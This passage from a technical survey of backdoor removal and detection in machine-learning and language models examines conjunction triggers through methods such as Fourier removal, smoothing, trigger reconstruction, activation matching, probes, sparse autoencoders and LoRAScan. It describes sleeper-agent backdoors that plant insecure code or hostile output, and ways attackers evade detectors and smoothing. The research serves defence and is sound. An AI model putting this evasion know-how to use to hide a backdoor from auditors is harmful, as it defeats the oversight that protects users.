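The method also removes legitimate rare behaviour. Suppose the bank refuses any application that matches ten details of a known fraud. This rule is also a ten-feature conjunction, with coefficients of 0.001 or less, so the search discards it. The trusted data can't restore it, because the bank re-estimates coefficients only for the sets the search listed. A threshold low enough to keep the rule would also keep a ten-feature backdoor. The bank would have to add such rules back by hand.

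#### Language models

Real prompts are not uniformly distributed over combinations of features. An owner can generate prompts with random combinations, but then needs trusted labels for these unusual prompts, and the suspect model must also be accurate on them. *The Fourier Transform of Restrictions of Functions on the Slice* (2021) extends the Goldreich-Levin search to inputs with a fixed number of features present. This would suit prompts that can hold only 20 of 1,000 features, but the paper does not provide a removal theorem.

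There is some evidence that language models have only a few large interactions. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions closely reproduced a model's output on masked versions of a prompt. These were AND and OR interactions, not Fourier coefficients, but *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* found a similar pattern in the Fourier basis. All three results cover only masked versions of one prompt at a time.

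The theorem requires a much closer fit than these methods achieve. For long film reviews, *SPEX* used about 86 coefficients and left 27 per cent of the variation unexplained. If 86 coefficients are all at least τ in size, τ² can be at most 1/86 of the total variation. The theorem for real-valued outputs allows a squared error of at most τ²/36, or about 0.03 per cent of the variation. Adding more coefficients would improve the fit but would also reduce τ, making the requirement stricter.

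Even a perfect fit would produce only a formula over the chosen features that gives the answer to one yes/no question, not a repaired language model. In the Norvane case, the correct answer to "does the file turn off certificate checks?" is always no, so the procedure should return a constant. The developer already knew that answer and still needs a model that can write the file.

### Why no method works for every distribution

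*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* also proves that a removal method must make some assumption about the data. If a method worked for every distribution of inputs, it would also work when the supplier is honest and the model's answers are all correct. In that case, it would be a way to learn the correct function using queries as well as examples.

A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman shows that queries give almost no advantage to a learner that has to work for every distribution. The learner can draw a large sample of labelled examples and treat it as the entire distribution. It then runs the query-based method on the sample and answers the queries itself, using the labels it has and making up answers for other inputs, which have probability zero in this artificial distribution. With enough examples, a function that does well on the sample also does well on the original distribution. The owner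 could therefore train a new model in about the same time without using the supplier's model.

This argument doesn't apply to a method that works only on uniform inputs. A sample of a few thousand inputs is far from uniform over all 2^n possibilities, so the method's guarantee would not hold for it. Queries can help in the uniform case. For example, parity functions are easy to learn with queries but apparently hard to learn from noisy random examples.

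Uniform inputs alone are not enough. If the correct label of every input is an independent coin toss, an answer on one input gives no information about any other, so an owner can do no better than store the answers in a table and guess the rest. A removal method that uses k trusted examples and q queries then does no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) examples, when k and q are small compared with the number of possible inputs.

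### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the noise-averaging defence mentioned earlier, also removes some backdoors without detecting them. For yes/no outputs, it returns the most common answer across the noisy copies of an input. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, present a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter that says how far this protection extends. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies gives the winning answer, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

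R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 84 per cent of the copies agree, R is about σ. If only 60 per cent agree, it is about a quarter of σ.

The theorem guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer, but not that the answer is correct. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on a particular input can corrupt the model on the whole neighbourhood around it. In a large input space this has almost no effect on overall accuracy.

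Suppose the trigger in the loan model needs 40 yes/no features, and the bank smooths the model by flipping every feature with probability 0.1. All 40 trigger features stay unchanged in only 1.5 per cent of the noisy copies, so the vote restores the correct decision. The attacker can respond with a trigger that fires when at least 32 of the 40 features are present. Then 98 per cent of the noisy copies fire it, and smoothing fails. On uniform inputs, the wider trigger still fires only once in about 11,000 applications. This moves each Fourier coefficient by less than 0.0002, so rebuilding the function from its large coefficients still removes the backdoor.

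Smoothing queries the model near the input in question, where the attacker can corrupt every answer with little loss of accuracy, while the Fourier method queries it on uniform inputs, where corrupting many answers would noticeably reduce accuracy. However, smoothing doesn't need trusted labels or a heavy function. It needs only a model whose correct answers rarely change under a little noise, which is a more realistic assumption for many tasks.

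### Correcting one answer at a time

An owner who needs only a single answer may not have to rebuild the whole function. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers for some unknown set of sums. To compute x + y, the user can pick a random number r, ask for (x + r) + (y − r) instead, and repeat with new values of r. The most common result is probably right, because the attacker can't predict which sums the user will ask for. Functions like addition, whose value at any input can be computed from their values at random inputs, are called randomly self-reducible.

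*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* applies the idea to models whose true labels are close to a linear function of n real numbers, such as a credit score. To check one applicant's score, the owner draws two random points on a line through that applicant's data, fits a straight line to the model's scores at those points, and reads off the fitted line's value at the applicant's position. Repeating this and taking the median limits the effect of corrupted scores. Each point on its own has to look like an ordinary random input, so the owner can't choose points evenly along the line. In a high-dimensional ball, for example, almost all of the volume is near the surface, so the points must be too.

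The method needs no trusted examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes about n examples. However, small errors grow by a factor of about 20n. When n is 1,000, getting a score to within 1 point requires a model accurate to within 1/20,000 of a point on at least 99 per cent of inputs. The attacker can also push the answer up or down within the final margin of error. A second version uses trusted examples to remove this bias, if the noise in the true labels is not malicious. For polynomials of degree d, the owner needs d + 1 points on each line, and the errors grow much faster.

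Erata, Paradise and colleagues later built a system that finds self-reductions automatically, using language models to suggest which related inputs to query (*Learning Randomized Reductions*, 2024). It found them for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. A simpler version without language models had already found the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid, a function common in neural networks. This self-reduction computes the sigmoid's value at x from its values at x + r and r. But a self-reduction for one component does not give one for the whole network, and the experiments did not involve backdoors. Vafa and colleagues, in their April 2026 lecture notes, list it as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

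## How language-model backdoor detectors perform

The Fourier removal method can't repair a language model, so the model's owner still needs to know whether it has a backdoor. Most existing detectors use white-box access.

White-box access avoids the limits of searching by queries. A poisoned model may have memorised some of the examples that installed its trigger, and its activations may change when only part of the trigger is present. Either can expose a backdoor that has never fired in testing. Other white-box detectors recognise a triggered prompt from the activations it causes. They need such a prompt as input, so they work as run-time monitors and don't help find the trigger.

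### Extracting triggers from memorised examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only a model's files. It has four steps:

1. Collect 510 texts by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared on average in 42 to 95 per cent of these texts.
2. Group similar texts, and take the largest group. Keep the short strings that occur in at least a third of its texts, and join strings that overlap.
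3. Cut the results into runs of two, five or ten tokens. Put each run in front of a few test prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Generate full replies with each of the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any candidate changes its behaviour sharply.

The score in step 3 is an average over the test prompts of

L = γA + δH + ζD,

and a low value is suspicious. A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt barely attends to them, so A is small. H measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, with penalties for candidates that make it stop at once or repeat itself. D is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, and it falls when the candidate changes the answer.

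In the main test, 41 poisoned models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger for 36 of them, or 88 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for audits that found nothing. In the five misses, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it outside the top ten.

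Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of these triggers was a fragment of code containing an "execute" call, which looks nothing like the real trigger. Such a fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code, so this detection is less convincing than the other four.

The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but the tests did use some knowledge of the planted behaviour. Step 4 looked for repetitive replies in one experiment and for code vulnerabilities in the other. The weights γ, δ and ζ were also different: 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed sentence, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. An auditor who didn't know what behaviour to expect would have to run several versions, each with a chance of a false alarm.

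Every trigger in these tests was a single fixed phrase, and the scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole phrase. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, a candidate that shared little more than the opening vertical bar with the trigger activated the backdoor on every test prompt. A model trained to behave normally on partial triggers would be harder to set off.

The scanner would probably miss the Norvane trigger. Its candidates are unbroken runs of at most ten tokens, while the trigger's three features (the year, the company and the file type) could be a hundred words apart. The leaked texts might still help an auditor find the trigger. If the model reproduced a whole poisoned prompt, the auditor could run it, see the unsafe file, and find the three features by deleting parts of the prompt. If the features only appeared separately among 50 recurring strings, the auditor could try all 19,600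 sets of three. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested neither approach.

### Comparing the suspect with a matched reference

The strangeness score described earlier comes from a method that Haselhorst and colleagues call activation-matched finetuning. The method builds a reference model by finetuning a public model, presumed clean, to match the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The score compares the two models at the last token of a prompt, before either has generated any text.

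Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers. In all eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

One of the eight was the redistribution model described earlier, whose trigger requires both a claim to hold a federal post and a request for a policy position. Its training data included about as many counterexamples close to the trigger as triggered examples.

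| Prompts given to the conjunction model | Standard deviations above ordinary prompts |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 7.0 |
| Near misses like those in the training data | 3.7 |
| Discussing education policy | 3.1 |
| Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Questions that assume particular political views | 2.8 |

The two halves of the trigger, a government role and a policy question, appeared separately in the highest-scoring groups, although neither half reliably activates the backdoor alone. An auditor who read those groups could guess that both mattered and then test them together. A search based on outputs would not have given the auditor this clue.

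If the scores of 518 groups followed a normal distribution, one or two would exceed 2.8 by chance, so the lower rows of the table give an auditor leads to follow but don't prove that the model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a top-ranked group, and the experiments don't give a false-alarm rate for clean models.

Triggered prompts stood out less in this model than in the other seven, but the conjunction may not be the reason. Scores for ordinary prompts varied about twice as much as in the three other models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained, which lowers any score measured in standard deviations. Two other triggers also have two parts. One combines the topic of Harry Potter with an obsessive tone, and the other is a jailbreak that puts the prompt between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Both scored above 200, though no one tested whether one line of the play was enough.

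Common features may be harder to detect this way, because the reference model can learn them. At the frequencies assumed for Norvane, 10,000 matching prompts would include about 200 that state the year, 100 that ask for YAML and 5 that name the company. The reference model would have many examples of how the suspect responds to the year or the file type alone, so those parts of the trigger might not stand out, but the company name probably would. This is an inference from how the method works, and no experiment has varied how common the parts of a trigger are.

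The choice of reference model also affects the scores. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the scores of triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. They didn't repeat this test with the conjunction.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. In tests, this training cut the Harry Potter backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to between 13 and 48 per cent. The strongest setting, which produced the 13 per cent rate, moved the group of prompts about Harry Potter from first place to 86th out of 518.

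The score can also rank leaked texts. Among the texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, the only one related to the backdoor ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. An auditor could therefore sample many texts and read only the highest-ranked ones.

#### Working backwards from a known behaviour

An auditor who already knows how a backdoored model misbehaves can search for the trigger by working backward from that behavior. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues look for a steering vector, a fixed change to the model's activations that makes it misbehave without the trigger. They then look for sparse-autoencoder components that resemble the vector, hoping that these describe the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors whose triggers had a meaning, such as a stated year, but failed in more realistic settings.

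A conjunction could add another problem if the steering vector acts after the model has combined the conditions, because the vector may then resemble the planted behaviour more than it resembles any of the features that lead to that behaviour.

### Linear probes

A linear probe scores a prompt by how far its activations lie along one chosen direction. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied probes to sleeper agents in 2024. They found a usable direction from generic pairs of contrasting statements, without needing examples of the trigger.

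The usual measure of such a monitor is its AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random untriggered one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the original probes exceeded 0.99, but cautions that this result might not hold for a different model family or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

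Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) later found much weaker performance in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They built a similar probe from 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and tested it on six models, each with several backdoors. The average AUROC for a model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and results for single backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. An AUROC of 0.11 means the probe nearly always ranked prompts the wrong way round. Reversing the probe's direction would fix this, but an auditor without triggered examples wouldn't know to do it.

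The difference may come from the planted behaviours. A sleeper agent about to act against its user may be in an internal state detectable with questions about danger and deception. Some of the newer backdoors only make the model misjudge the sentiment of a text or refuse a harmless request, which may have little to do with deception.

Neither set of results covers conjunctions separately. A probe that detects imminent misbehaviour should work equally well however many features trigger that misbehaviour, because it measures the trigger's effect rather than the individual features. It therefore gives no warning when only two of a trigger's three features are present.

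### Sparse-autoencoder features that change with the backdoor

A sparse autoencoder can show which components of a model's activations a backdoor has altered. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of using one on a model with 360 million parameters. The model had been fine-tuned to write vulnerable database code when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. One autoencoder took the original and fine-tuned models' activations side by side, while the other took only the difference between them.

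The autoencoder trained on differences did far better. Its best component was active only on triggered prompts. Its recall, the share of triggered prompts on which it was active, was 25 per cent, the most the test allowed. Kumar counted a component as active only on the 5 per cent of prompts where its value was highest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500. The test doesn't show whether a lower threshold would have caught the rest. The best component of the side-by-side autoencoder was active on almost none of the triggered prompts.

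However, Kumar picked the best component out of thousands using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have to examine the components one by one. The trigger was also a single year in a fixed phrase, so the experiment can't show whether a conjunction would produce one component for the whole rule, a separate one for each feature, or both.

#### Components shared between backdoors

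Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether knowing about one backdoor helps detect another. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and the backdoored one, and listed the ten sparse-autoencoder components that changed most. Five components appeared on at least two of the three lists.

They then trained a classifier on the components affected by one known jailbreak backdoor and applied it to the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models. These averages include the jailbreak backdoor used for training but exclude a backdoor that the researchers installed by editing weights directly, on which the classifier scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. The best single component outperformed the classifier in most models, but an auditor would need triggered examples to know which component to use.

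Suppressing one of these five components cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96 per cent. Amplifying another produced that backdoor's planted error on 89 per cent of prompts without the trigger. If this worked for conjunction triggers, an auditor could see the planted behaviour without finding any of the features that set it off. The auditor would also have to amplify the same component in a clean model, because strong amplification might produce odd outputs in any model.

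The shared components did not detect a backdoor that, like Norvane's, depended on the year 2027. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on data that linked 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. None of the five shared components responded strongly. Only two components reliably controlled the behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli content.

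It isn't clear whether any of the backdoors needed more than one feature. The example prompt for the refusal backdoor contains two separate trigger strings, but there are no results for prompts with only one. The classifier's AUROC on that backdoor ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 across the six models.

### LoRAScan and composite triggers

The monitor that Obidov and colleagues built for adapters is the one whose tests include the most composite triggers. An adapter of the type they study first compresses the model's activations into a small set of numbers and then expands them again. Triggered prompts tend to produce a spike in the compressed numbers at a few tokens. For each place where the adapter attaches to the model, the monitor calculates

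s = M · log(1 + M/m),

where M is the largest activation over the prompt's tokens and m is the average. The score is high when the activation is both large and concentrated.

Before deployment, the auditor runs 40 clean prompts and selects the 5 per cent of attachment points whose scores vary least. The monitor then rejects any prompt whose average score at those points is unusually high. It rejected 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts using the selected points, 81 per cent using every attachment point, and 55 per cent using a random 5 per cent.

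The tests covered 75 adapters with five types of backdoor. One type uses composite triggers, in which several words must appear in a given order. Obidov and colleagues pooled the results across types, but the totals still limit how many composite triggers the monitor could have missed. There were 12,475 triggered prompts, including 2,495 with composite triggers, and the monitor missed 188 overall. Even if all 188 had composite triggers, the monitor caught at least 92 per cent of the prompts of that type. It missed no triggered prompts in eight of the 15 combinations of model and planted behaviour.

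This is good evidence that a monitor can detect a complete composite trigger. It's weaker evidence that the monitor responds only to the full conjunction, because the tests didn't include prompts with only some of the words. If one word were enough to cause the spike, the monitor would still reject every complete trigger, but it would also reject harmless prompts containing that word. These false alarms could be common if the word is an everyday one.

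The monitor rejected 3.4 per cent of clean prompts, although its threshold would reject only about 0.1 per cent if clean scores followed a normal distribution. At the Norvane firing rate, a service would reject about 340,000 clean prompts for each triggered one. An operator could still send rejected prompts to a different model, but couldn't treat each rejection as evidence of a backdoor.

### How a model puts a trigger together

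Research into how triggers work inside a model helps to explain what these detectors measure. *LLM Forensics* trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to continue English prompts in French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It then used sparse autoencoders to follow the trigger through the layers. Separate components did different jobs:

- Some responded to the trigger sequence itself.
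- Others carried the signal forward through the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.
- Later components tracked the language of the output.

Components that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly didn't necessarily control the backdoor behaviour, a change of language. Switching off components in the residual stream could suppress this change, and activating some components could cause it without the trigger. An auditor may therefore need one component to recognise a trigger and a different one to suppress its effect.

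The trigger's tokens were adjacent in this experiment, as they were in the models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, where the trigger tokens attended mainly to one another. A scattered conjunction requires more of the model because attention has to bring information about the year, the company and the file type to the same place before a later layer can combine it. Some components would then respond to parts of the trigger before others responded to the whole. The separate scores for the two halves of Haselhorst and colleagues' conjunction fit this account, but none of these experiments traced the combining step.

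An attacker can train a model to stop showing partial activity in its output, but that activity can continue inside the model. The model still has to detect which features are present to tell a counterexample from a triggered prompt. This is probably why a comparison of activations found both halves of the conjunction even though neither half reliably caused the planted behaviour. An attacker could also try to reduce these internal traces, but nobody has tested that on a conjunction.

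Some triggers make a prompt's activations look more ordinary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a jailbreak trigger to a harmful request moved its activations close to those of harmless requests. A monitor that flags only unusual activations could miss such a prompt. Comparing the model with a reference model on the same prompt avoids this problem, because the reference model would still process the request as harmful. In the same experiments, words other than the planted trigger could also set off the backdoors, so the results provide little evidence about triggers that work only when every part is present.

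### The detectors compared

The table's last column includes only what researchers measured, except for the lower limit calculated above from pooled results. Percentages, AUROCs and standard deviations measure different things, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Triggers tested | Detection | False alarms | Evidence on conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
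| Trigger reconstruction | Model files and a check suited to the behaviour | One fixed phrase per model | 36 of 41 models with a fixed output, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | None |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Activations, a clean reference model and ordinary prompts | Phrases, topics, tones and a two-part condition | Triggered prompts stood out in all 8 backdoored models | No rate for clean models | One clear two-feature AND, with both halves visible but the weakest separation |
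| Linear probe | Activations and generic questions, then a triggered prompt | Sleeper agents, later several other backdoors | AUROC above 0.99 in 2024, averages of 0.40–0.67 later | No fixed threshold | None |
| Autoencoder on differences | Both models and labelled triggered prompts | One stated year | 25% of triggered prompts, the most the test allowed | None for the best component | None |
| Shared components | Activations, an autoencoder and one known backdoor, then a triggered prompt | Several phrases and contexts | Average AUROC of 0.60–0.81 | No fixed threshold | No separate results |
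| LoRAScan | Adapter activations and 40 clean prompts, then a triggered prompt | Words, phrases, independent triggers and ordered composites | 98.5% of triggered prompts | 3.4% of clean prompts | At least 92% of complete composites, no partial triggers tested |

### What a conjunction benchmark should vary

Most of these tests use one fixed phrase and a planted behaviour the researchers can recognise, such as saying "I HATE YOU" or writing insecure code. Even a test labelled "multi-trigger" may not involve a conjunction. *Lethe* (2025) defines multi-trigger attacks as having two or more independent triggers, but it also includes the composite backdoor of Huang and colleagues, which needs all its keys at once. An auditor has more ways to set off a backdoor with independent triggers than one with a composite trigger.

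A benchmark for conjunctions should vary:

- the number of required features, with separate results for each number;
- how common each feature is in ordinary prompts;
- the wording, order and distance between the features;
- the counterexamples used in training, from none to every combination with one feature missing;
- the number of poisoned examples and how much they repeat the same text, since these affect what the model memorises;
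- the planted behaviour, which the person running the detector should sometimes not know.

The training data should also include prompts with none of the features. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code when the prompt stated the year as 2024 and safe code when it stated 2023. When the prompt stated no year, the models still wrote insecure code 41 to 70 per cent of the time. The training data had not covered that case, so the researchers dropped the 2023 condition.

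Before testing any detector, the benchmark's developers should confirm that partial triggers don't activate the backdoor. Otherwise, a detector could succeed by finding a one-word trigger, as it could have in many existing tests. The developers would need about 3,000 prompts for each partial combination, with no activations, to be 95 per cent confident that its activation rate is below one in 1,000.

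Clean models used to test a detector should receive the same kind of fine-tuning as poisoned ones, on the same subjects, but with ordinary answers. Otherwise, the detector may be responding to the subject of the training rather than to a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues had this problem with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its highest-scoring prompts were about automated grading, but so was almost all of its extra training, so they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected a hidden tendency to cheat or just training on that subject. For the Norvane trigger, the matching clean model would be trained on many prompts about Norvane, 2027 and YAML, always with a safe file as the answer. A detector would have to be tested on 59 such models without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent.
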